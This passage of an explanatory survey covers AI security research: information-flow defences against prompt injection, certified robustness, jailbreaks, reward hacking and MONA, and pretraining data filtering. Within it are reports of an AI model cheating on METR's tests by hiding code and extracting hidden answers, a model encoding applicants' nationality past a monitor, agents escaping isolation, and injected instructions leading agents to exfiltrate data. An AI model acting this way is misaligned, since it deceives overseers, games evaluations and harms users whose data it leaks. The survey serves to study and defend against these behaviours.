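Costa and colleagues' results show why the checks are still necessary. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With the checks off, some attacks succeeded against every planner they tested, including FIDES. When neither system had checks, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic agent because it hid data from the planner. With the checks on, it completed 8% more tasks than the basic agent using GPT-4o and 16% more using the reasoning model o1. Under these rules, a basic agent can no longer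 act once it reads an email, whereas FIDES can keep the email in a variable and continue.

Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle, independently tested Progent. Their results haven't been peer reviewed. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the rules, and ran eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings three times. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack aimed at the model that writes the rules did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but they acknowledge that their attack may have been weak.

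Under attack, the agent also completed only 27% of its tasks with Progent, compared with 45% without it, and the system called the model about fifteen times as often. Shi and colleagues had found little loss with GPT-4o, so a small model may be bad at writing rules. In one of the three settings, no attack succeeded even without a defence, because the model ignored the injected text and kept answering the user's question. Including that setting lowers the average attack success rate both with and without Progent, but it isn't evidence of whether Progent works.

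These designs may reduce performance less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL, without its data rules, on a benchmark of professional tasks that several agents share. The success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. The planner has to predict what the data will look like without seeing it, and stronger models are presumably better at that.

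### The same flaw between two agents

CaMeL protects one agent, but companies increasingly link several. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it and told a third agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The coordinator's program built that last request like this:

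```
"Send this summary to Julie via Slack: " + summary
```

This is the same flaw as in the login page. The database contained an injected instruction, which passed into the summary and then into the request. The third agent treats the coordinator's requests as its user's words, so its planner trusted the instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. All three agents worked as designed, but the guarantee failed because one agent's data became part of another's instructions.

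The fix is also modelled on the parameterised query. Each request between agents has two parts, a message that the receiving planner reads and a set of values that it can't see. The interpreter blocks the request if the message contains anything that came from a tool. In the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with the divided requests. All the attacks that got past the separate protections had crossed from one agent's data into another's instructions.

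### Wrong labels and leaks outside the labels

The labels belong to the trusted base because the check relies on them but cannot verify them. If Ana copies a paragraph from a stranger's website into her request, the software treats it as her own words. Narisetty and colleagues also note that the released version of FIDES treats a value as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Treating unlabeled values as untrusted would be safer but would block more legitimate work.

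Some newer designs use finer labels. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) specify which source may fill each part of an action. In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and post a report in a named code repository. Text from the PDFs may fill the report, but only the user's request may supply the repository's name. Hidden text in a PDF therefore can't redirect the report, nor can the agent do so by mistaking a table heading for the repository's name. When Zheng and colleagues merged all sources into one trusted category, their checker accepted 94% of the actions it should have refused. They haven't yet tested attacks on the labelling itself.

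A proof of such a system can also cover less than the system people run. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that their design blocks certain flows. The design checks the origin of the data and the user's authority just before each tool call. The proof covers only flows that the system's records represent, and it applies only to a strict version of the design. The experiments had good results, but they used a looser version that can restore a call after one of the two checks has blocked it.

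Even correct labels can miss information that escapes indirectly. Garby and colleagues describe such a leak in CaMeL, an example of a classic problem in computer security. Suppose a program sets `rich` to true, then sets it to false if a customer's bank balance is below some limit. When the balance is high, the second assignment never runs, so the tracker never marks `rich` as secret. But anyone who sees that `rich` is still true knows the balance is high. If the program sends an email only when `rich` is true, sending it reveals the same information.

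Costa and colleagues accept leaks of this general kind in FIDES. FIDES tracks secrets that pass directly from value to value, but an observer might still learn something from which tools the agent calls. Blocking that too would mean forbidding almost every outgoing action once the agent had read anything confidential.

Garby and colleagues instead designed a small programming language for agents and proved that its tracking is sound. They used Lean, a proof assistant like the one used for seL4. Like seL4's confidentiality proof, their theorem compares two runs that differ only in the secret, but it compares probabilities because a language model's answers are partly random. The agent runs on the same interpreter they proved correct. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's data rules turned off. Like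 most such theorems, theirs doesn't cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes.

Someone also has to choose the right rules, and permissions that seem harmless can be dangerous. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses eleven real attacks on agents, including one on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. The tool asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running a common command for testing network connections. An injected instruction could make the tool use that command to send out passwords. Enforcing the approval rule perfectly would not have stopped this, because the rule allowed the command.

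### Text that does harm without an action

A check on actions can't catch a false sentence in a permitted email. The outsider who failed to get Ana's mailbox can still try to change her summary, so that Dana reads that the project is on schedule when it isn't. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that he could also add a request, such as asking Dana to approve a payment or ignore a security alert. Because the email would come from Ana's account, Dana would have little reason to doubt it. If Dana has her own assistant, the text could also carry an injection aimed at it.

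In the CV example, nearly all the danger is of this kind. The recruiter's system only produces a score, and the score has to depend on the CV. If she uses a separate reader for each CV and accepts only a number from one to ten, an applicant's hidden text can't change anyone else's score or make the system send an email, but it can still raise his own score from four to nine. For this system, the design outside the model limits the damage but leaves the original flaw in place.

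### Tasks where the data has to steer

The email task was easy to plan because Ana's request determined every action. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-independent, but many useful tasks aren't. If Ana says "do the tasks due today in my to-do app", the planner can't choose its actions until something has read the list.

Some of these tasks allow a compromise. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to add any meeting requests in her email to her calendar. The planner can write both branches in advance, so the reader only has to answer yes or no for each email. FIDES records the type of each answer in its label, so a rule can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source but block free text. An outsider who causes the reader to answer incorrectly can put a false meeting in Ana's calendar, but he can't add an action to the plan. The details of the meeting still have to come from his email. Costa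 and colleagues describe this exception as an escape hatch, and Garby and colleagues note that the published evaluation of FIDES never used it.

The to-do list has no such solution, because its entries could require almost any action. The usual answer is to ask the user for approval, but people who get many such requests start approving them without reading them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and recommend agents that do less. By contrast, a website that adopts parameterised queries can still do nearly everything it did before.

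### The planner's own choices

All these labels and plans limit what an outsider can make the system do, but not what the model might do of its own accord. In FIDES, a call counts as trusted if the planner has read only trusted text. Suppose Ana's planner sends the summary as she asked, then deletes the original emails because of a flaw in its training. No outside text influenced the deletion, so the integrity check allows it.

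Limits on the actions themselves are more general. A Progent rule that permits only reading and sending would block the deletion, whatever caused it, and FIDES's list of permitted readers would still keep the emails from anyone not on it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, so that the limits hold against misaligned objectives as well as attackers. The surrounding software then has to withstand the model itself. The paper cites an incident in which OpenAI agents, during an internal evaluation, got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

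The paper explicitly does not address how to eliminate deceptive behaviour within models. An agent can behave deceptively even if it takes only permitted actions. For example, an agent that may write code can write a subtly faulty program, and an agent that may summarise emails can leave out an important one.

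## Provable robustness of neural networks to small input changes

The checks around an agent limit what its model can do, but they don't change how the model responds to an input. For image classifiers, researchers have proved that no sufficiently small change to a picture will alter the model's response.

An image classifier is a neural network that computes a score for each possible label of a picture, such as "tabby cat", and returns the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier now mislabels it. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows one in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A leading classifier correctly labelled a photograph as a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After an almost invisible change, it labelled the photograph "guacamole" with 99%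 confidence.

Random changes of that size almost never have this effect, so an attacker has to compute the right one. Training shifts a network's parameters in the direction that reduces its error, and the attacker instead shifts the picture's colour values in the direction that increases it. Each shift is tiny, but there are many thousands of them and they all increase the error.

Carlini admits that labelling a cat as guacamole will hurt nobody, but similar networks read medical scans and help to steer cars. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that an attacker can often make a classifier that outperforms people do no better than random guessing.

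### Ten years of broken defences

The most successful early defence was adversarial training, in which developers alter pictures to fool the network during training and teach it the right answers. This helps, but the developers' attack finds only some of the harmful changes, so a better attack may find others. Many other defences did worse. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) describes spending two months with three colleagues breaking thirteen of them.

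Carlini's talk includes a later case from a leading security conference. The defended classifier got 92% of ordinary test pictures right. When he ran its developers' own attack, accuracy rose to 100% on the pictures tested. An attack that improves accuracy is probably pushing in the wrong direction. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

Carlini sums up the field as "over nine thousand papers in ten years" with very limited progress. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, the best accuracy under a standard attack rose steadily until 2020 and then levelled off over the next four years. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, still calls the problem largely unsolved.

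Carlini acknowledges that researchers may have made the problem too hard by giving the attacker full access to the network. But the defences failed even though researchers could test them well with little effort, an advantage that ordinary software security lacks. Anyone who can train a network can also attack it automatically with nearly the same code, whereas nobody can find all the bugs in a C++ program that way.

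### Randomised smoothing

A proof would end this contest, at least for the changes it covers. But checking exactly whether any small change can alter a network's answer takes far too long for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the difficulty by proving something about a vote among many noisy copies of the picture. The method works like this:

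1. Take a picture x and add random noise to every colour value. The noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
2. Run the network on the noisy copy and record its label.
3. Repeat this with fresh noise many times. The label with the most votes is the answer of the "smoothed" classifier.
4. Compute the certified radius, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

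Here p_A is the probability that the network gives the winning label to a noisy copy of x, and p_B is the same probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. R is a distance between pictures, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each colour value. The theorem guarantees that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every picture less than R away from x.

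Suppose σ = 0.5, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, and 90% of the noisy copies get the label "cat" while the other 10% get "guacamole". Then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

To see why, we can think of the noisy copies as a cloud centred on x. An attacker who changes the picture moves the whole cloud by the same amount. Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst case for the defender is a flat boundary between "cat" and "guacamole", at right angles to the attacker's move. If 90% of the cloud lies on the cat side, this boundary is 1.28σ, or 0.64, from the centre. After a move of 0.3 towards it, about 75% of the cloud is still on the cat side. The share falls to one half only at 0.64, so no shorter move can change the winning label.

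The argument depends only on how the network votes. The theorem still holds for a badly trained network, but such a network gets a small radius or none. Like the parse(T) argument for queries, the result covers every change within its scope.

A robustness certificate also helps when someone may already have altered the picture. If the altered version has a certified radius of 0.64 and the original is less than that distance away, the network would have given the original the same label.

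### How small 0.64 is

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values. If an attacker spreads a change of 0.64 evenly over all of them, each value changes by

0.64 / √150,528 ≈ 0.00165

Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and on that scale the change is 0.42, less than half the smallest step the file can record. The attacker can also concentrate the change, for example by altering 100 values by 16 steps each. The noise changes a typical value by about 127 steps, so a noisy copy lies roughly 300 times as far from the original as the changes the certificate covers.

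Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winner and another 100,000 to find a value that p_A very probably exceeds. This left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that was too large, and took 110 seconds per image. Classifying an image without a certificate took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. If the vote is too close, the procedure abstains. An attacker can cause close votes, so he might still deny the user an answer, much as he can stop a Rust program by triggering a panic.

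### Certified accuracy since 2019

Researchers compare methods by certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly and certifies to a given radius. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, which hides detail in the picture. The classifier with the best result at radius 0.5 labeled 67% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 44% for the one with the best result at radius 3.0.

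Later work improved on this partly by using a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images by removing noise, to denoise each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The theorem still applies because the two networks together can be treated as one classifier. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) compares several methods on ImageNet. The denoising method, which dates from 2022, has certified accuracies of 54.3% and 29.5% at the two radii reported, higher than those of the paper's own method, which runs nine to twelve times faster.

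*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 32.7% at radius 1.5 and 24.8% at radius 2.0, compared with 19% at radius 2.0 for Cohen and colleagues. These are the best results among the methods it tested, but methods outside that comparison may have done better. Certified accuracy has clearly risen in seven years, but at radius 2.0 about three quarters of the pictures still don't get a correct label that is also certified.

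*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a much larger gain, with a certified accuracy of 81.0% on CIFAR-10 at radius 3.0, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. It measures distance by adding up the changes without squaring them, so its radii aren't comparable with the others here. It also saves time by estimating the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network. If the approximation overstates p_A, the radius comes out too large and the certificate may be wrong.

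### Networks with a built-in limit

Smoothing adds its guarantee to a finished network. Other researchers build the limit into the network itself, which is closer to what a memory-safe language does. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review ten years of this work. A function has a Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If a classifier's scores have a known L, then its answer can't change within a distance of

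(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

With L = 1 and scores of 2.0 for "cat" and 1.1 for "guacamole", the radius is 0.9/1.41, or 0.64 again. This certificate takes one run of the network instead of 100,000 and has no sampling error.

L is hard to determine. A network is a chain of layers, and L is at most the product of the layers' constants. For an ordinary trained network, that product is usually too large for the certificate to be useful. Designers therefore use layers whose constant can't exceed 1. Many of these layers multiply their input by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects it and so preserves all distances. In some designs, every setting of the trainable parameters produces such a layer, so training can't raise L above 1.

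That excludes oversensitive networks by construction, but it doesn't guarantee a useful radius. If the top two scores are nearly equal, the radius is close to zero, so training also has to push them apart. The limit also makes it harder for the network to fit the data. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with up to two billion parameters, while the earlier networks in their ImageNet comparison had fewer than 100 million. At radius 1.0 on ImageNet, their best network certified 22.4% of pictures and classified 41.0% of unaltered pictures correctly. The best earlier network in their comparison had certified 14.2%, but smoothing had already certified 37% in 2019. At a radius of only 0.14, the figures were 41.2% certified and 57.0% correct on unaltered pictures.

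In Hu and colleagues' tests, certified accuracy kept rising as they made the layers wider, so larger networks may do better. Their certificate assumes exactly orthogonal matrices, but their training method only approximates these to save time. It corrects the accumulated error after each pass through the data, so the correction step is part of the trusted base.

### Changes the radius doesn't describe

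People want a classifier to ignore any change to a picture that doesn't matter to them. The robustness theorem covers all the pictures within a certain distance of the original picture, x. This set doesn't match the set of pictures that differ from x only in ways that don't matter to people.

Nobody would notice if someone brightened every colour value in the 224 by 224 picture by one step out of 255, but this would move the picture a distance of √150,528/255, or 1.52, more than twice the certified radius of 0.64. Turning the camera slightly would usually move it much further. The classifier may handle both changes correctly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it will.

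The ball can also include changes that do matter. A chest X-ray might have a faint spot, six pixels wide and six high, that is 15 steps brighter than the surrounding tissue. Removing the spot changes 108 colour values by 15 steps each, a distance of 0.61. If the X-ray with the spot has a certified radius of 0.64, the classifier provably gives the same answer with and without it. Ignoring such a spot would be desirable in a holiday photograph, but in an X-ray it might be what the doctor was looking for.

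Brau and colleagues make the related point that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier is confidently wrong about a picture, the certificate guarantees the same wrong answer throughout the ball. Certified accuracy allows for this by counting only correct answers, but that requires test pictures with known labels.

A different measure of distance changes what the guarantee covers. Many researchers instead limit how far any single colour value may move, often to 8 steps out of 255. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) shows that a certificate under one measure can reveal little about robustness under the other. Its network was certified on 70.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures at radius 0.14, but got only 21.0% right under an attack that could move every value by up to 8 steps. Moving every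 value the full 8 steps changes these small pictures by a distance of 1.74, about twelve times the certified radius.

Methods designed for the 8-step limit do better against it, but they lose a lot of accuracy on unaltered pictures. The best one in that comparison certified 35.3% of pictures and classified 52.0% of unaltered ones correctly. With a 2-step limit, the same method's figures were 62.6% and 79.5%.

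Researchers have also certified classifiers against other kinds of change. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists versions of smoothing for rotations, shifts and more general transformations of a picture. Each version extends the guarantee to one more defined family of changes. No formula defines all the changes that a person would call irrelevant, and the X-ray example suggests that no single formula could suit every use.

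Rando and colleagues accept this and call resistance to changes within the ball necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A classifier that fails on invisible changes isn't robust. A certificate rules out that failure for the pictures it covers, which none of the broken defences could do.

### Certificates for language models

Robustness is harder to prove for text because words can't change by tiny amounts, as the colour values in an image can. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that text has no direct counterpart to normally distributed noise. It extends smoothing to models that answer questions about pictures, but leaves the design of "noisy prompts" as an open problem.

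For programs that sort text into categories, researchers have found substitutes. *CluCERT* (2025) randomly masks some words, replaces them with similar ones and takes a majority vote over the results. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses random deletions. Such a certificate could be useful for a spam filter, because it would show that a spammer can't get a message through by changing two or three words.

The number of edits between two sentences is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. Changing one letter turns "do not approve the payment" into "do now approve the payment". A certificate covering that edit would guarantee that the model treats the two sentences alike, which its user doesn't want. "Withhold the money" means much the same as the first sentence but is many edits away from it.

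Building the limit into the network is also harder for modern language models. They are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to weigh the words in a text against each other. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention has no Lipschitz constant, because the input helps set the weights that the layer applies to it. Designers have built modified versions that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of image networks. Smoothing works with any network, so it avoids this problem, but it still needs a suitable kind of noise.

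The failures that most worry developers of language models aren't limited to small changes to an input. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. Rando and colleagues point out that limiting the size of the change made sense for images because the right answer depends on the image. Replacing a cat with a dog isn't an attack, since the label should change. Weapon instructions are unacceptable whatever the user typed, so there is no starting text to measure changes from, and every possible input has to be considered. Harmful content also has no formal definition. Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether content is harmful, but attackers can sometimes fool that model too.

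Without a definition or a limit, developers mostly train models to resist the attacks they know about. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares this with patching programs written in memory-unsafe languages. Its examples include harmful requests that got past a model's training when translated into another language or encoded in base64, a way of writing data as plain letters and digits. Both methods preserve the request but change nearly every character, so a certificate for small edits would not have covered them.

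Researchers could define a narrower problem, such as resisting any jailbreak that adds at most twenty words to a fixed request. Rando and colleagues favour work on such precise problems because progress on them can be measured, although a real attacker wouldn't keep to the limit. One reason for hope, according to Carlini, is that text gives an attacker far fewer possible inputs than an image does. However, he worries that nobody could tell whether a defence had worked. He says he can test a defence for an image classifier in two days, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to do the same for a language model.

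## Removing reward hacking and dangerous knowledge at training time

Some researchers are trying to set up a language model's training so that certain failures never develop, rather than training them away afterwards. To prevent cheating, they remove the reward that would teach the model to cheat. They also remove text containing dangerous knowledge from the training data, or confine what the model learns from that text to a part of the network that they can delete.

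### Models that cheat on their tests

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means scoring well on the training or test measure in a way the designers did not intend. If developers reward a coding model for passing tests, it can learn to write either correct programs or programs that recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers. The second approach earns the same score and is often easier.

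METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, ran into this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in working time for a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. On one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. On another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores such attempts:

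| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust and says the wording of the tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges cases of cheating on tasks and fabricated research results in its published account of the model.

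The usual response is to patch the reward so that this trick no longer earns reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that people must then recognise the bad behaviour, find a fix that doesn't break the model, and replace the running system before it does serious damage. Automated repair could speed this up, but something would still have to detect the failure. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated so openly. If a later model seemed to cheat much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

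### When a reward cannot be hacked

Developers wouldn't need patches if they could find a reward that no behaviour can exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a reward exists. They distinguish the true reward, which measures what people want, from the proxy that training uses. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and J(π) is the average total reward of policy π. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

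J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the score but makes the result worse. If no such pair exists, raising the score can never make the result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning just the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. That leaves eight possible plans, and of any two, the one with the higher proxy score is at least as good for the owner.

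The same proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans each room half the time. Its average proxy score is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, and its average true reward is 1.5. If it switches to cleaning the attic 60% of the time and the kitchen 30%, the proxy score rises to 1.1 but the true reward falls to 1.4.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. If every probabilistic policy is possible, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks nothing. The reason is that the total reward is a weighted sum:

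J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy takes that action in that situation, with later occasions counting for less. When two rewards rank policies differently, some small shift in these frequencies raises the sum for one reward and lowers it for the other, as the shift from kitchen to attic did.

The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current ones. It also assumes that the policy can shift a little in any direction. The result still holds if we consider only high-scoring policies or only nearly deterministic ones, because these can also shift slightly. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, like the eight cleaning plans, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking.

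A language model doesn't fit either case exactly. Its parameters vary almost continuously, but even billions of them can't produce every possible policy over every possible text. Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite sets of policies without room to shift in every direction allow an unhackable proxy, while others don't. So the theorem doesn't prove that every proxy for a language model is hackable. But an unhackable one would have to agree with the true reward about every adjustment that training could make, which seems very unlikely for all but simple tasks.

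The definition is also strict. It counts a pair of policies even if the harm is tiny or training would never produce them, so a hackable reward doesn't always lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, in which the proxy must correlate with the true reward under an ordinary base policy. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy did. Suppose the robot's base policy is to clean each room half the time, for a true reward of 1.5. Optimising the attic-and-bedroom proxy isn't hacking, because it gives a true reward of at least 2. Optimising the attic-only proxy may give just 1, which would count as hacking.

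Under the looser definition, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a useful guarantee for the rewards its method produces, but only that optimising them will do no worse than the base policy. Under the strict definition, Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must limit the possible policies, limit the optimisation, or stop relying on rewards.

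### How MONA changes the objective

MONA, developed at Google DeepMind, limits the optimisation. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a trick that pays off later. Training works like this:

1. The agent takes one action, such as writing a set of tests.
2. An overseer (a person or another model) scores the immediate result.
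3. The overseer also forecasts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what actually happens next.
4. Training adjusts the agent's choice of that action using only these two scores. Rewards for later actions don't count towards it.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action at time t that maximises the expected value of

r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

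where r is the reward at each step and γ, which is at most 1, determines how much later rewards count. MONA replaces this with

r_immediate(t) + r_approval(t)

The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer's forecasts reward.

One of Farquhar and colleagues' test environments shows the difference. A model reads a programming problem and writes ten tests for it. Another model scores these tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. The first model then writes the program, and its score depends on how many of its own tests the program passes. The score for the tests counts a tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose the program would pass 60% of a thorough set of tests and 100% of a trivial set. With γ = 1, the credit for writing each set is:

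| Tests | Score for tests | Later score for program | Credit in ordinary training | Credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training therefore teaches the model to write trivial tests. MONA gives it no incentive to do so, even if nobody notices that the tests are trivial.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about these incentives using a diagram with arrows from each action to everything it influences. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action. In ordinary training, such chains run through every later state and reward, but in MONA they reach only the current state and the two current scores.

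The theorem describes the training objective, not the trained model's behaviour. An action that looks good for its own sake can also happen to set up a hack, which the agent can then exploit at the next step. The model may also have learned a tendency to cheat from other training. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't guarantee that there will be no multi-step hacks, even with perfect optimisation.

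### Tests on code, loans and a camera

In the programming environment, the researchers trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash ten times with each method. With ordinary training, the model wrote simple tests and got high scores, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA led to lower scores but better programs. Unusually, the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at these problems for training to improve it much. They suspect this affected what it learned.

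In the second environment, the model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicts the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time.

With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on an applicant's nationality through the tone of its rewrite. One application came from a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The model's rewrite praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the rewrite warned that she had very little disposable income. The monitor caught almost none of this. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing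 the nationality did not affect its performance.

The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinarily trained model still hid the information. So the penalty probably didn't cause the hiding, and the model may have avoided mentioning nationality from the start. This makes the experiment poor evidence that monitors teach models to conceal things, though it doesn't weaken the comparison with MONA.

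The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole, and the camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent is meant to push in one box. An agent that plans far enough ahead learns to block the camera with a box and then push both into the hole, but an agent trained with MONA doesn't. Adding noise to the overseer's forecasts made performance worse, but even with a lot of noise, letting the agent look a few steps ahead could restore the intended behaviour without the hack.

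In a fourth environment, two agents bid against each other in auctions. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to collude, but it never did so reliably, so the test could not show whether MONA prevents collusion. The other three environments were designed to provoke multi-step hacking, and the two language-model tasks had only two steps each. Their results show that MONA can work, but provide little evidence of how it would perform over hundreds of steps of real programming.

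MONA's results have had little replication. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeated the grid experiment with learned forecasts instead of hand-built ones. It found no hacking, but its training runs had at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. According to the paper, the learned overseers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything, including how to cheat. It didn't attempt either of the language-model tests, which appear to have no published replication.

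### The hacks MONA leaves and what it costs

MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming environment, the model can still write a program that checks for each test input and returns the expected output. MONA also does not prevent flattery, where a chatbot earns a good rating by agreeing with the user.

If a developer used similar tasks for training, MONA would probably remove the incentive for only some of Sol's cheating. An exploit in an intermediate submission helps the model only later, when it uses the tests that the exploit revealed, so MONA would not reward the exploit unless the overseer approved of the exploit itself. But submitting a stolen answer would still get a high immediate score if the grader checked only the answer.

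Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect, and advise developers to make each step the largest unit they can judge accurately. With very capable models, that unit may be small.

The overseer is part of MONA's trusted base. Since approval is a reward, the agent has an incentive to make its actions look useful to the overseer. The forecasts must also not depend on real outcomes. In one variant of the loan test, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish each task and used the copy's result as the approval score. The hidden signals returned because the copy responded to them. A prediction market could fail in the same way if its traders noticed the signals and correctly bet that the model would score well.

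MONA can also prevent a model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo made a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A human overseer would have given it a low approval score. In theory, MONA still finds an optimal policy if the overseer's forecasts exactly match the future reward under the best possible policy, and it does at least as well as an expert if they match what the expert would achieve. But no real overseer forecasts that well, and Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they consider detection and patching sufficient.

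### Filtering dangerous text before training

A model can't repeat a fact that it has never learned and can't work out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how far this can protect open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Someone who has the parameters can fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of text) to undo its training to refuse requests. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier safeguards consistently failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

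They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. To find text related to biological weapons, they used two filters:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a list, which a language model compiled from 24,453 biology papers. About 91% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it considers dangerous.

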